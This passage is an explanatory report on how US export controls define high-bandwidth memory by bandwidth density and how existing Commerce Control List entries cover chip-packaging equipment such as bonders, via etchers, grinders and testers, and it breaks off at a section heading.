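# Defining controlled chip-packaging equipment by technical parameters or by tool name

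## What are packaging tools, and how does a control list describe a machine?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has used these controls to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In December 2024, it extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit next to a processor and feed it data very fast.

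HBM depends on advanced packaging, which joins several chips close together in one package, side by side or stacked, with dense connections between them. The machines that do this are called packaging tools. A government can describe the tools it wants to control by setting a technical threshold, as US rules do for HBM itself, or by naming a type of tool regardless of its performance, as the MATCH Act, a US bill, does for one group of packaging machines.

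AI processors often sit idle waiting for data, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, report that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip and that every major AI chip maker uses it. Three companies make 97% of HBM: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. They make it separately from the processor, and a later packaging step joins the two, so a government can control HBM as a separate product.

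### Making an HBM stack

An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies on top of a base die. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry. Most of the manufacturing is the same as for any other DRAM. *HBM*, by the equipment maker Applied Materials, counts about 700 steps for a conventional memory chip and about 19 more materials engineering steps for HBM.

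The extra work starts with the through-silicon via (TSV), a vertical metal connection through a chip that links the layers of the stack. A plasma etching machine makes the hole by switching rapidly between removing silicon and depositing a protective film on the walls, so that the hole goes deep without widening. A second machine lines the hole with oxide to insulate it. After a thin metal seed layer is added, an electroplating machine fills the hole with copper. An air pocket in the copper can spoil the connection. Lam Research, a US company, sells a machine for each of these jobs (Syndion for etching, Striker for the liner and SABRE 3D for the copper). One of its vice presidents told Alsop (2024), in *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up*, that all major memory manufacturers use them. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026)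 describes a competing plating machine from Applied Materials that fills vias less than 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide and more than ten times as deep as they are wide. Plating also forms the microbumps, the tiny solder bumps that connect one die to the next, so the same kind of machine serves two steps. A stack of HBM4, the current generation, has more than 20,000 vias, according to an SK hynix talk reported in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

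Next a grinder thins the wafer from the back so that the finished memory stack stays within a height limit. The memory must not stand taller than the processor beside it when a cooling plate goes onto the package, and a processor wafer is 775 micrometres thick. The industry standard for HBM4 therefore caps the stack at 775 micrometres, so adding a layer means thinning the others. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that the memory dies in SK hynix's 16-layer version are about 50 micrometres thick. Silicon that thin bends easily, and Applied sells a deposition machine that coats the dies with films whose stress counteracts the warping.

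A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies. DISCO of Japan is the dominant supplier of both grinding and cutting machines, with an estimated 60–70% of the market in 2025 according to Morningstar's *Disco Corp*. Blades have done most of the cutting since the 1970s, but the use of lasers is growing. DISCO's *Laser Saw Shipments Exceed 4,000 Units* (2026) reports that the company sold its first 2,000 laser saws over the 18 years up to 2020 and the next 2,000 in the six years after. Some of these saws are used to make very thin memory, in a process that reverses the usual order. A laser first weakens the wafer along the cutting lines, and the dies separate when the grinder thins it. DISCO's machines also cut power semiconductors, which are unrelated to memory.

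A bonder then stacks the layers, placing one chip or wafer on another and joining them. The three memory makers do this in two ways. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and press and heat each layer in turn, as Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars* describes. The film melts and fills the gap around the bumps, so the bonder joins the dies and fills the gaps at the same time. SK hynix uses a method called mass reflow with moulded underfill. It places all the dies first, melts all the bumps together in one heating step, and then fills the gaps with a liquid epoxy compound. The filling step requires a separate moulding machine, and TOWA of Japan is a leading maker of these.

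The two methods use more similar machinery than this suggests. When SK hynix moved to 12 layers in 2023, it had to use dies 40% thinner than before, and they warped. To keep them flat, it briefly applied high heat to each die as it went onto the stack, fusing the die's bumps to the die below and holding it in place until the main heating step. Hanmi Semiconductor, a South Korean company, sells bonders for both methods under the same product name, "TC bonder". Hanmi took 71.2% of revenue from TC bonders for HBM in the first three quarters of 2025, ahead of SEMES with 13.1% and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics with 5.6% each. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) reports these figures, which come from the research firm TechInsights by way of Hanmi.

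A single dead die can ruin a stack of a dozen, so manufacturers test the dies before bonding them, and SK hynix tests each finished stack again before shipping it. Advantest of Japan is the leading maker of memory testers. The last step is to mount the stack beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring that carries signals between the two. HBM4 needs 2,048 data lines, twice as many as HBM3, and an ordinary circuit board has no room for them. Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement 2.5D packaging, and it has its own bonders. Hanmi supplies these too. Chiang (2026) reports in *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* that the company showed five 2.5D machines alongside its memory bonders in October 2026.

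### Thermocompression, hybrid bonding, and dies against wafers

A thermocompression (TC) bonder picks up a die, lines up its microbumps with the pads below, then presses and heats it until the solder joins. The pressure helps break the thin layer of oxide that forms on metal surfaces and blocks current. In mass reflow, a fast machine places the dies and an oven melts all the joints at the same time. Placement can be fairly imprecise when the bumps are large. According to *Advances in waveguide to waveguide couplers for 3D integrated photonic packaging*, a review of photonic packaging, the main drawback of thermocompression is that it is slow, since the machine bonds one die after another.

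Hybrid bonding joins two surfaces without solder. Each surface has copper pads set in an insulator, usually silicon oxide. A polishing machine makes it extremely flat, and cleaning and plasma treatment prepare it to stick. The bonder then aligns the two surfaces and brings them together at room temperature. Weak forces between molecules hold the insulator together at once. An oven then heats the parts to more than 200°C, which strengthens that bond and joins copper to copper. The mechanical joint therefore forms before the electrical one, and any slip in between is permanent. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, consider the method necessary once the bond pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring connections, falls to 10 micrometres or less. Some of them work for Besi, the Dutch company with the strongest position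 in the market, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But memory makers also expect to need hybrid bonding for taller stacks, because removing the bumps closes the gap between layers and allows thicker dies for the same total height.

Hybrid bonding requires very clean surfaces. Do, Wee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* that a particle far smaller than a pad can hold the surfaces apart and leave a void much wider than itself. Testing is also difficult, because a test probe scratches pads and sheds particles. One engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* describes polishing the surface again after each test. The bonder therefore tends to come with other equipment attached. According to industry sources, SK hynix's first order of a hybrid bonding system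 for mass production was a single line that combines Applied and Besi machines, at about 20 billion won ($15 million). Anyone who writes "hybrid bonder" into a law must specify whether the term covers only the unit that places the die or also the cleaning and plasma units around it.

For now this is mostly preparation. Current HBM still uses microbumps, and SK hynix does not expect to adopt hybrid bonding before HBM5. Samsung is moving sooner. *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line* (Wang, 2026) reports plans for about 50 hybrid bonders at the company's Pyeongtaek campus, for logic chips as well as memory.

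Samsung's line will place single dies on a wafer. Manufacturers can also bond two whole wafers face to face and cut them up afterwards, which takes a different machine; EV Group of Austria is a leading maker. Wafer-to-wafer bonding is more exact, and it is faster because one alignment serves every chip on the wafer, but the manufacturer can't leave out the bad dies. Suppose that 95% of the dies on each wafer work and that the faults fall at random. If a manufacturer bonds twelve such wafers, every layer will work in only about 54% of the stacks (0.95 to the twelfth power). Die-to-wafer bonding avoids most of this loss because the manufacturer can test the dies first and use only good ones, which may differ in size and come from different factories, but the machine must align each die separately. Woychik and colleagues expect wafer bonding to suit memory, where all layers share one layout,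 and die bonding to suit packages that mix different chips, though Samsung's plan shows that a memory maker may choose die bonding.

### The parts of a list entry

The US lists controlled dual-use goods in the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3B001, the main entry for chip-making machines, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production, test and inspection equipment. In 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips and HBM, the A stands for finished equipment and components. D stands for software and E for technology, the technical knowledge needed to develop, make or use an item. The last three digits identify the entry and roughly indicate the reason for the control. If the first of them is 0, the control is usually for national security, and if it is 9, the control is usually lighter and often imposed by the US alone.

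The letters matter because a control in one group can lead to controls in others. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds a machine under B, it can also amend the matching software and technology entries, as it did in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The same rule made clear that a licence key that unlocks a controlled machine falls under the corresponding software entry. The definition of a bonder can therefore also determine whether its drawings and control software are controlled.

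Each entry lists the reasons for control below its code and a short heading. For 3B001 these are national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism, though not all of them apply to every paragraph of the entry. The reason determines the licence requirement. For many goods, the exporter looks up the reason and the destination in a table called the Commerce Country Chart, and a mark in the box means the sale needs a licence. For other goods, the entry gives the destinations directly. The chip-making machines that BIS added in 2022 and 2023 need a licence for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS may still grant the licence, and the entry also lists exceptions that let an exporter sell without one.

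The last part of the entry describes the goods themselves in lettered and numbered paragraphs. "Having all of the following" means that a machine must meet every condition in the list that follows, so each added condition makes the entry narrower. "Having any of the following" means that one is enough. The paragraph on lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns on a wafer with light, uses "all". In the October 2023 version, it covers scanners with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre) that meet two conditions: they can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and their overlay, which is how closely they line up one printed layer with the layer below, is 2.40 nanometres or less. A scanner that prints 40-nanometre features with an overlay of 3 nanometres meets only the first condition, so the paragraph does not cover it.

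A machine outside one entry may still fall under a less strict one. If no entry on the Commerce Control List describes it, it belongs to a residual class called EAR99, and most exports in that class need no licence. Exports for dangerous uses may still need one, as may exports to buyers on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk.

### Four ways to define a machine

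A drafter who wants to cover bonders for HBM has four basic methods to choose from.

The simplest way for a control list to describe a machine is to name it or its function. The MATCH Act does this for through-silicon via equipment. Such wording covers old and new etchers alike, as long as they make vias. For bonders, the entry might just read "thermocompression bonders".

A drafter can instead define a machine by a measured property. One example is the overlay limit of 2.40 nanometres for scanners. The natural counterpart for a bonder is placement accuracy, or how far from its target the machine may set a chip. This is the purest form of parameter-based definition, because the entry applies if a number passes a threshold.

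An entry can also cover a machine based on what it can produce. The scanner paragraph does this with its 45-nanometre features. For a bonder, the test might be whether it can build a stack of twelve layers. Exporters can calculate a scanner's capability without printing anything, because the regulations supply a formula that derives the smallest feature from the wavelength and the lens. No comparable formula exists for the number of layers a bonder can stack, which depends on the dies, the film and the skill of the factory as much as on the machine.

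The fourth method relies on what the maker designed the item for. Entry 3B002, for instance, covers certain test equipment "specially designed" for semiconductor devices. US regulations define this phrase with a two-stage test, which differs from the everyday meaning the phrase suggests, an item with only one purpose. An item meets the first stage if its development gave it the properties that are peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance or function in the entry. A part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software also meets the first stage if it is for use in or with a controlled item.

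That would cover every screw, so the second stage releases some items. It releases ordinary fasteners, parts that match the function, performance and fit of a part already in production for an uncontrolled machine, and parts that their maker developed from the start for both controlled and uncontrolled machines. For example, a camera inside a controlled bonder can be released if the supplier has documents from the time of development showing that it meant the camera for ordinary assembly machines too. The bonder itself cannot be released this way, because the second stage applies only to parts, accessories, software and similar items, not to complete machines. A part's legal status can therefore depend on its maker's records, and may differ between two cameras that perform identically.

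Real entries often mix these methods. The heading of 3B001 begins with a function, equipment for manufacturing semiconductor devices, and adds "specially designed" components and accessories. The scanner paragraph beneath it combines a kind of machine, a capability and a measured property. 3A090 sets a separate threshold for HBM based on memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth divided by the area of the package or stack. In the December 2024 rule, BIS described its controls as calibrated to affect advanced chip production without significantly disturbing commercial supply chains, and accepted that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

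## How does the bandwidth-density definition of HBM work?

The HBM entry that BIS added to its list in December 2024, 3A090.c, rests on one number. It covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per square millimetre. The formula uses the memory's footprint, which is its area seen from above:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the package or stack (mm²)

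A stack that moves 500 GB/s and covers 100 mm² has a bandwidth density of 5 GB/s per mm², so the entry covers it. BIS's formula does not include the stack's height or number of layers. Micron gives a bandwidth of more than 1,200 GB/s for a 24 GB HBM3E stack, while Siemens (2026) gives up to 1,180 GB/s for a 36 GB one. If the two have the same footprint, the second stores 50% more data at almost the same bandwidth density.

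A company needs a licence to send such memory to Macau or to any country in Group D:5, which includes China. BIS will presumptively refuse the licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. It will presumptively approve sales to other companies' sites there, such as a US company's plant in China. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would have achieved little. BIS therefore extended the entry to memory that companies make abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. The entry remains in force. In November 2026 BIS introduced a control on AI chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely, but excluded HBM stacks from it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

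### Why BIS divided by area

A limit on bandwidth per stack would have been simpler, but chip designers could have avoided it by using more, smaller stacks. With a limit of 400 GB/s, for example, an HBM3E stack with 1,180 GB/s on 100 mm² would exceed it. Four stacks with 295 GB/s on 25 mm² each would not, yet together they would deliver the same bandwidth from the same area. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected that designers could make this switch at little extra cost. Dividing bandwidth by area removes the benefit of switching, because each small stack has the same density as the large one, 11.8 GB/s per mm².

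For finished AI chips, BIS uses total bandwidth rather than bandwidth density. When it began to consider some sales to China case by case in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set two limits for these chips, one on processing performance and one of 6,500 GB/s on "total DRAM bandwidth". A company can't get under the bandwidth limit by dividing the same bandwidth among more stacks, because the limit applies to their sum. Five HBM3E stacks at 1,180 GB/s each come to 5,900 GB/s and six come to 7,080 GB/s, whatever the size of each stack. Density is the better measure for memory sold separately, since BIS can't know how many stacks the buyer will put around a processor.

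### What the technical note adds

A technical note below the entry specifies what to measure and what counts as HBM. If a stack is inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the whole package, which is larger than the area of the silicon inside.

The note also covers memory that does not follow the HBM standards of JEDEC, the industry body that sets common specifications for memory chips. Any DRAM chip counts as HBM if its bandwidth density is above 2. Without this sentence, a maker could have changed the layout of the connections slightly and argued that the result was no longer HBM. The drawback is that the entry is open-ended, so it would also cover a future graphics or mobile memory chip with a density above 2.

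The note also excludes a package that combines HBM with a logic chip if the package's dominant function is processing. BIS reasoned that other entries, which set limits on processing performance, already control such products when they matter. But a package that combines a weak processor with very good memory may fall under neither control. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reports that smugglers have begun to exploit this exclusion to get HBM into China. The weakness lies in the exclusion, because the density threshold would correctly identify the same memory if it applied.

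BIS did foresee a related argument, that a seller might claim an HBM stack is itself a combination of memory and logic because its base die contains logic circuits. The note therefore keeps HBM under the entry when it is permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface and handles the electrical signals to the processor.

### Working the sums

Bandwidth is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line. Makers state line speeds in gigabits per second (Gb/s), so the product is divided by eight to get gigabytes per second (GB/s). HBM2E, a generation from around 2020, has 1,024 lines. Synopsys (2021) lists its speed as 3.6 Gb/s per line, which gives a bandwidth of 1,024 × 3.6 ÷ 8, or about 461 GB/s. Ordinary memory has far fewer lines. Yu (2022), in *Semiconductor Memory Devices and Circuits*, puts the usual width at 32 lines for graphics memory (GDDR)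 and 64 for ordinary computer and mobile memory (DDR and LPDDR).

Footprints differ between makers and generations, so the table below assumes 100 mm² for every type to show the effect of bandwidth alone. The last column does not depend on this assumption. It gives the area at which each type would have a density of exactly 2, and anything smaller falls under the entry. The speeds for HBM2, GDDR7 and LPDDR5X are typical industry figures, and the HBM4 row assumes that each line runs no faster than in HBM3E.

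| Memory | Data lines | Speed per line (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density on 100 mm² | Area at which density is 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 256 | 2.6 | 128 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 4.6 | 230 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2 | 1,180 | 11.8 | 590 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 9.2 | 2,360 | 23.6 | 1,180 |
| GDDR7 (graphics) | 32 | 32 | 128 | 1.3 | 64 |
| LPDDR5X (mobile) | 64 | 10 | 80 | 0.8 | 40 |

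On equal footprints, the fastest ordinary memory here reaches 1.3 and the slowest HBM reaches 2.6, with the threshold between them. That gap is only a factor of two, but the real one is probably wider, because graphics and mobile chips come in packages and BIS counts the whole package. The memory that current AI chips use is clearly above the threshold. HBM3E has about nine times the bandwidth density of graphics memory, and HBM4 has about 18 times. A 20% error in a footprint would not bring either below the threshold.

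A maker could try to fall outside the entry by spreading the same bandwidth over more area. For HBM3E, the stack or its package would have to grow to 590 mm², nearly six times the assumed size. Space beside the processor is scarce, so a customer could fit far fewer stacks and would lose most of the bandwidth they buy HBM for.

The empty space exists because graphics memory connects to the processor through a circuit board, which limits the number of data lines. When Micron described HBM2E, it estimated that the best boards have room for only about 384 lines per processor, enough for 12 memory chips with 32 lines each. Twelve GDDR7 chips would supply about 1,540 GB/s, only a third more than one stack of HBM3E. Makers of graphics memory can raise the speed of each line, but adding thousands of lines would require the fine wiring of an interposer, and the resulting product would be very similar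 to HBM.

### The second number, 3.3

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold of 2. The threshold therefore covers all HBM, old and new, almost as the name would, but a seller can't avoid it by relabelling the product. BIS added a second number to separate less advanced HBM from the rest. Its *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some exports without a licence if the density is below 3.3. BIS regards memory at or above that level as more sensitive.

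HBM2E would need a footprint of more than 140 mm² to fall below 3.3, while HBM2 would need only 78 mm². On the assumed 100 mm², HBM2 qualifies and HBM2E does not. This second threshold separates versions of HBM, which are much closer in density than the products on either side of the first. A faster version of HBM2, at 2.4 Gb/s per line instead of 2.0, would have a density of 3.1 on 100 mm² but 3.4 on 90 mm². The details of measurement therefore matter here, and the technical note doesn't specify whether "memory bandwidth" means the standard's maximum, the advertised speed or a measured result. For processors, BIS specifies the theoretical peak and assumes the highest value that the manufacturer claims.

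A low density is also not enough to qualify. The exception is for chip designers who buy HBM and have a packaging company join it to their processor, and it has several conditions:

- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, with no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors are excluded.
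- The site must not be a facility in Macau or a D:5 country that also produces advanced chips.
- The finished product must stay below the limits for AI processors, apart from some work under a separate temporary licence.

The remaining duties depend on who owns the packaging site. A site whose owners are from the United States or a listed partner country must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Any other site must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the HBM units inside. If the count differs by more than 1% from the number shipped, the exporter must either resolve the discrepancy before shipping again to that designer or site, or report it to BIS within 60 days of finding it. Shipments under the exception have their own reporting code, which BIS announced in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*.

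BIS relies on bandwidth density alone when products differ widely on that measure, but it adds conditions on the buyer, the shipping route and the number of units when their densities are close.

### Three tests for an equipment threshold

The HBM definition works for three reasons, and each can serve as a test for a threshold on packaging machines.

Bandwidth matters for AI because processors sit idle when memory cannot supply data fast enough, and this shortage has grown. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the data-centre chips that Nvidia released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their computing speed at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. Over a decade, those rates multiply computing speed by about 130 and bandwidth by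 about eight. Nvidia began to use HBM in data-centre chips in 2016 and kept graphics memory for desktop chips, so the technical line between the two memory types also matches a commercial division. Area matters too, because space around the processor is limited. Micron describes a typical HBM2E system as having four to six stacks, which would supply roughly 1,800 to 2,800 GB/s. The same number of HBM3E stacks would supply 4,700 to 7,100 GB/s.

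Bandwidth density is an incomplete measure of how useful memory is. It doesn't account for capacity, although BIS argued that advanced processors need more capacity as well as more bandwidth. A threshold based on it also covers HBM in products unrelated to AI, and BIS acknowledged that some HBM ends up in consumer electronics. Such a threshold can still work as long as a buyer can't get most of the benefit from a product with low bandwidth density.

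A threshold doesn't need to be very precise if the items of concern lie far from ordinary ones, because small errors and small design changes then leave every product on the same side. The HBM definition meets this condition comfortably for current generations at 2 GB/s per mm², but less well at 3.3. The reason for the gap also matters, because the next model may fill a gap that only reflects what companies happen to sell this year. The gap between HBM and graphics memory depends on a different way of connecting the chip, which is harder to change than a setting or a speed grade.

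An outsider can work out an HBM stack's bandwidth density by dividing the bandwidth its maker advertises by the stack's area, which anyone who has the stack can measure. A seller, a customs officer and a court should therefore all get about the same answer.

A performance limit is hard to apply when outsiders can't check the value, as happened with AI processors. Foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, had to judge whether a customer's chip exceeded the limits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), customers could misstate the performance, and contracts could prevent the foundry from analysing the design file, which might not settle the matter anyway. Another company might also do the packaging later and turn permitted chips into a product above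 the limit. BIS concluded that it needed metrics that the companies involved could verify, such as the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows at once, and the number of transistors. These proxies are easier to check than performance but less directly relevant. Even a product threshold can therefore be too hard to verify if the product is a custom design with confidential specifications. HBM avoids most of this problem because its three main makers advertise its performance to customers.

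### Why a stack is easier to define than a machine

A memory stack's properties, such as its number of data lines and its footprint, are fixed when it leaves the factory, but a bonder's performance depends partly on the factory that runs it. The drafter of a control-list entry for a machine must therefore decide whether to control the machine's performance, which the exporter may not know, or some feature of its construction, which may turn out not to matter.

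The rule that introduced 3A090.c also contains repairs to machine entries where BIS had chosen the wrong feature. These concern equipment for depositing thin films on wafers:

- One entry, for growing silicon layers, had specified the atmosphere inside the chamber. BIS removed this condition so that the entry would cover all systems with similar performance, whatever their architecture or configuration.
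- Two others had required a high vacuum or an inert atmosphere while the wafer moved between process steps. BIS dropped the requirement because the pressure may vary from system to system, and relied on performance criteria instead.
- In a fourth, BIS found that the parameters did not cover the machines it was aiming at. It deleted the text, since other entries already covered them.

BIS found these faults little more than a year after it published its broad set of controls on such equipment in October 2023. The bandwidth-density definition of HBM is very unlikely to fail in the same way, because bandwidth per unit of area is the quality that BIS wants to restrict. A chamber's atmosphere or pressure only indicates what the machine might produce, and a competitor may get the same result under different conditions.

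Machines can also change after the sale, whereas nobody can add data lines to a finished memory stack. BIS noted in the same rule that some items contain dormant features which a customer can buy later and activate with a licence key, and that these can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one. A bonder might also get better cameras or new alignment software in its third year of use.

A control entry for a machine also has to account for more varied uses. Bandwidth density measures how well HBM performs its one function. A bonder that stacks memory may also assemble camera sensors or communications chips, and its placement accuracy may matter as much for those. Even an exact, easily verified threshold can fail to separate the machines a control targets from those that ordinary factories buy, if both have the same specifications.

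## Which packaging machines do US lists already define, and by what parameters?

US control lists set numerical limits for machines that etch through-silicon vias, but cover bonders in only a few lines of general wording at least 25 years old. No entry for chip-making equipment mentions thermocompression or hybrid bonding. The parameters below come from *The Commerce Control List* (1996) of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as it stood on 12 August 2026.

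### Bonders in entry 3B991

Entry 3B991 covers a wide range of less sensitive equipment for making electronic parts. Its only reason for control is anti-terrorism, so the entry alone does not create a licence requirement for an ordinary buyer in China. Paragraph b.3 deals with machines for assembling integrated circuits. It covers a program-controlled die bonder that has all of the following:

- special design for "hybrid integrated circuits"
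- a stage, the moving table inside the machine, with more than 37.5 mm of travel in both directions
- a placement accuracy finer than ±10 micrometres

The accuracy limit therefore never applies alone. A hybrid integrated circuit combines bare chips with other chips or components in a single unit, and the term is unrelated to hybrid bonding. The list names "multichip" circuits as a separate type, so the maker of a memory bonder could argue that its machine is for multichip circuits and falls outside the paragraph, however accurate it is.

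The limit would cover almost every bonder for advanced packaging. If connections are 10 micrometres apart, a die that lands 10 micrometres off target lines up each pad with the neighbouring connection, so any machine for such work must be far more accurate. The paragraph also doesn't specify which statistic the accuracy refers to, whereas a lithography limit elsewhere in 3B991 refers to three standard deviations ("3 sigma").

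Another line of b.3, which may matter more, covers program-controlled equipment that makes several bonds in a single operation, whatever its accuracy. Its examples are older types: beam lead, chip carrier and tape bonders. Read literally, the line also covers a thermocompression bonder, which joins all of a die's microbumps when it presses the die down. It fits less well when the joints form later in an oven, as solder joints do in simple mass reflow and copper joints do in hybrid bonding. Because the entry doesn't define "bond", the maker of a hybrid bonder has a stronger argument that the line doesn't apply than the maker of a thermocompression bonder, even though the hybrid bonder is more advanced.

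A 2001 copy of the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 3*, the electronics part of the list, already sets the same conditions for die bonders, with the same numbers. The wording is probably older. A nearby note exempts certain mask-making machines that were on sale before 1980, and another line refers to "unembargoed" circuits, which suggests that the wording originated in the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc.

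BIS has since tightened its limits for other machines, but the limit for die bonders is still ±10 micrometres. The 2001 list covered scanners that could print features of 500 nanometres or less, and that limit is now 45 nanometres. Part of the difference comes from a new constant in the formula, but with the 2001 constant, today's limit would still be 126 nanometres, about a quarter of the old one.

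### Thinning, cutting and testing

Paragraph b.1.k.1 of 3B991 covers specially designed equipment for working on the back of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres and then separating them. It appears to cover the grinders and saws that prepare memory dies for the tallest HBM4 stacks. Sixteen of these dies must fit within a height of 775 micrometres, so they average less than 50 micrometres thick. But a grinder may start with a wafer several hundred micrometres thick, and the paragraph does not specify whether the limit applies before or after the work. A maker could also argue that its grinder falls under a note exempting machines that lap or polish one side of a wafer.

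Test equipment has its own entry, 3B992, also controlled for anti-terrorism reasons only. It covers program-controlled wafer probers, the machines that make electrical contact with dies before the wafer is cut, if they can position more finely than 3.5 micrometres, test devices with more than 68 terminals, or test above 1 gigahertz. A prober for HBM wafers is likely to meet at least one of these conditions. The memory tester connected to it may not be covered, because a note exempts testers specially designed for memories from the main limits on integrated-circuit testers. The 2001 text did not have this exemption.

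### Via etchers

Via etching is the only packaging step for which BIS has written a modern performance threshold. Paragraph 3B001.c.4, which it added in December 2024, covers equipment designed to etch through-silicon vias that has all of the following:

| Property | Limit in 3B001.c.4 |
|---|---|
| Silicon etch rate | More than 7 micrometres per minute |
| Variation in etch depth across the wafer | 2% or less |
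| Aspect ratio of the via (depth divided by width) | 10:1 or more |

A via 50 micrometres deep meets the third condition if it is no more than 5 micrometres wide. At the minimum rate, etching it would take about seven minutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security believes that the aspect ratio separates the vias in advanced packaging from those in older products. It chose the other two conditions because a factory needs speed and uniformity to make vias in large volumes with few defects. The entry gives no formula for the variation in depth, which engineers can calculate in several ways.

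All three conditions must apply, so a machine that etches 20:1 vias at 6 micrometres per minute falls outside c.4, though it may still fall under an entry that doesn't mention vias. Paragraph 3B001.c.1.c covers dry etchers that cut mainly in one direction and have three features: pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. Paragraph 3B993.c.3, another addition of December 2024, relaxes the switching time to 500 milliseconds and the number of elements to ten. Via etching relies on rapid switching between gases, so some via etchers may have all three features. A simpler machine can fall under 3B991, which covers single-wafer dry etchers with as little as automatic cassette handling and load locks, chambers that let wafers in without breaking the vacuum.

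Paragraph 3B001.c.3 covers a later step, the reveal etch. After a grinder has thinned the wafer, this machine removes the last of the silicon from the back until the ends of the vias show. It must have all of the following:

- two or more independent radio-frequency sources
- two or more independent gas sources
- a way to compensate for differences in wafer thickness left by the grinder
- a detector that recognises when the vias are exposed

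BIS explained this paragraph in the December 2024 rule but didn't list it among the rule's new equipment entries. Unlike c.4, the paragraph sets no limit on speed or precision. It defines the machine by its construction and functions, so a competing design with only one radio-frequency source would not be covered even if it exposed the vias just as well.

Machines in both paragraphs need a licence for any buyer in Macau or Country Group D:5. For c.4, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to review applications case by case when no end-use or end-user rule also requires a licence.

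### The other equipment added in December 2024

The remaining additions apply to making transistors and memory cells, which happens before packaging. Some come close to covering a packaging step, but none covers bonding or via filling.

| Paragraph | Machines covered | Link to packaging |
|---|---|---|
| 3B993.b.1 | Plasma doping of 300 mm wafers, with radio-frequency and pulsed direct-current power | None |
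| 3B993.c.2 | Etching insulators to an aspect ratio above 30:1, with openings under 40 nm | None; vias are micrometres wide |
| 3B993.d.4 | Depositing insulators with a dielectric constant above 35 in features above 50:1, using more than two metal precursors | None; the oxide that lines a via has a constant of about 4 |
| 3B993.f.2 | Imprint lithography with overlay above 1.5 nm and up to 4.0 nm | None |
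| 3B993.f.3 | Additions that raise the output of controlled scanners by more than 1% | None |
| 3B993.o.2 | Heating wafers above 1,000°C for less than 2 milliseconds | None; hybrid bonding uses lower heat for much longer |
| 3B993.q.1 | Finding defects of 21 nm or less on patterned wafers of 300 mm or more, with specified light or electron sources | Could cover some inspection before hybrid bonding |
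| 3B993.q.2 | Measuring wafer shape to improve advanced lithography, or focus and overlay with an overlay accuracy of 0.5 nm or better | None intended |
| 3B994.b.2 | Ion implanters, by beam current and energy, or by an angular accuracy of 0.1° or better | None |
| 3B994.q.3 | Optical measurement of 300 mm wafers, with software for non-planar transistors | None |

Paragraph p.3, an older paragraph that BIS moved into 3B993 in the same rule, may be more relevant to bonding. It covers equipment for dry removal of surface oxide before a process step, or for dry surface decontamination, and sets no numerical limit. The plasma unit in a hybrid bonding line has a similar function. BIS did not mention bonding when it explained the paragraph, so it is unclear whether p.3 applies to the plasma unit, but the wording could place that unit under a stricter entry than the bonder.

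BIS does control some packaging design software. Entry 3D992.b, also new in December 2024, covers software for designing packages that combine several chips, if it supports complex three-dimensional layouts and simulates signal loss and electromagnetic interference. The United States therefore controls some of the software for designing an advanced package more strictly than the bonder that assembles it.

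### How footnote 5 gives 3B991 more weight

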